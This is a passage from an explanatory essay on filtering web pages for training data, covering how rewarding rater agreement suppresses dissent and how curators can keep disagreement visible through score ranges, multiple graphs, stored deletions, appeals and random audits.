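Rewarding agreement can also weaken the disagreement that the method relies on. In September 2022 the system began raising raters' scores when their ratings matched a note's final status and lowering their scores when the ratings did not match. People needed a minimum score to write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so other changes could have contributed, although long-standing raters shifted more than new ones.

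Truth discovery is circular in the same way, because it raises its estimate of a source's accuracy when the source agrees with the winning answer. Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose weighting raters by consistency. Their method predicts each rating from the rater's usual leniency and viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the prediction. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority therefore keeps full influence. The method predicted unseen ratings better than X's method, but it doesn't test whether dissenters are correct, and a rater can be consistently wrong.

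### Keeping disagreement visible

A curator who cannot be sure which side of a dispute is right can still avoid hiding the dispute. The easiest way is to run the graph with several seed sets and extractors and store the lowest and highest score for each claim instead of a single score. The bacterium pages would get 0.29 to 0.79, while a settled fact about anatomy might get 0.93 to 0.96. If the curator deletes a page only when its highest score is below the threshold, the bacterium pages stay in the dataset. But the range reflects only the seed sets and extractors the curator tried. If every seed set in 1985 had come from standard textbooks, the range for the bacterium pages would have been narrow and wrong.

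Separate graphs from different curators cost more but can include alternatives that one curator would never consider. Suppose each of three graphs rejects 90% of false pages and 10% of true ones, with independent errors. Deleting only the pages that all three reject removes 73% of the false pages and 0.1% of the true ones, which is a good trade-off for most purposes. However, graphs built from the same textbooks will share errors, and the loss of true pages could stay close to 10%.

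Neither approach helps if evidence arrives after a page has been deleted. The curator should store every deleted page with its score, the reason for deletion and the version of the graph that produced it. With those records, a curator could have restored the three bacterium pages after the antibiotic trial of 1985–87 and scored them again. Stored deletions also preserve the original mix of views if the feedback loop described earlier has narrowed the corpus. They don't change a model that has already been trained, so the curator would also need a record of which models used which version.

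An appeal lets someone outside the process bring new evidence. It needs a judge other than the model that gave the first verdict. People also need to know that their page was deleted, and most authors of web pages never would. A random audit can partly make up for this by estimating how many deletions were mistakes. If people check 400 deletions and find that 10% were mistakes, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Checking one disputed claim for each deletion would take about 43 hours, at the 6.5 minutes per claim that the Wikipedia annotators needed. Organised groups can flood an appeals process just as they flood the web, so identical appeals should count as one.
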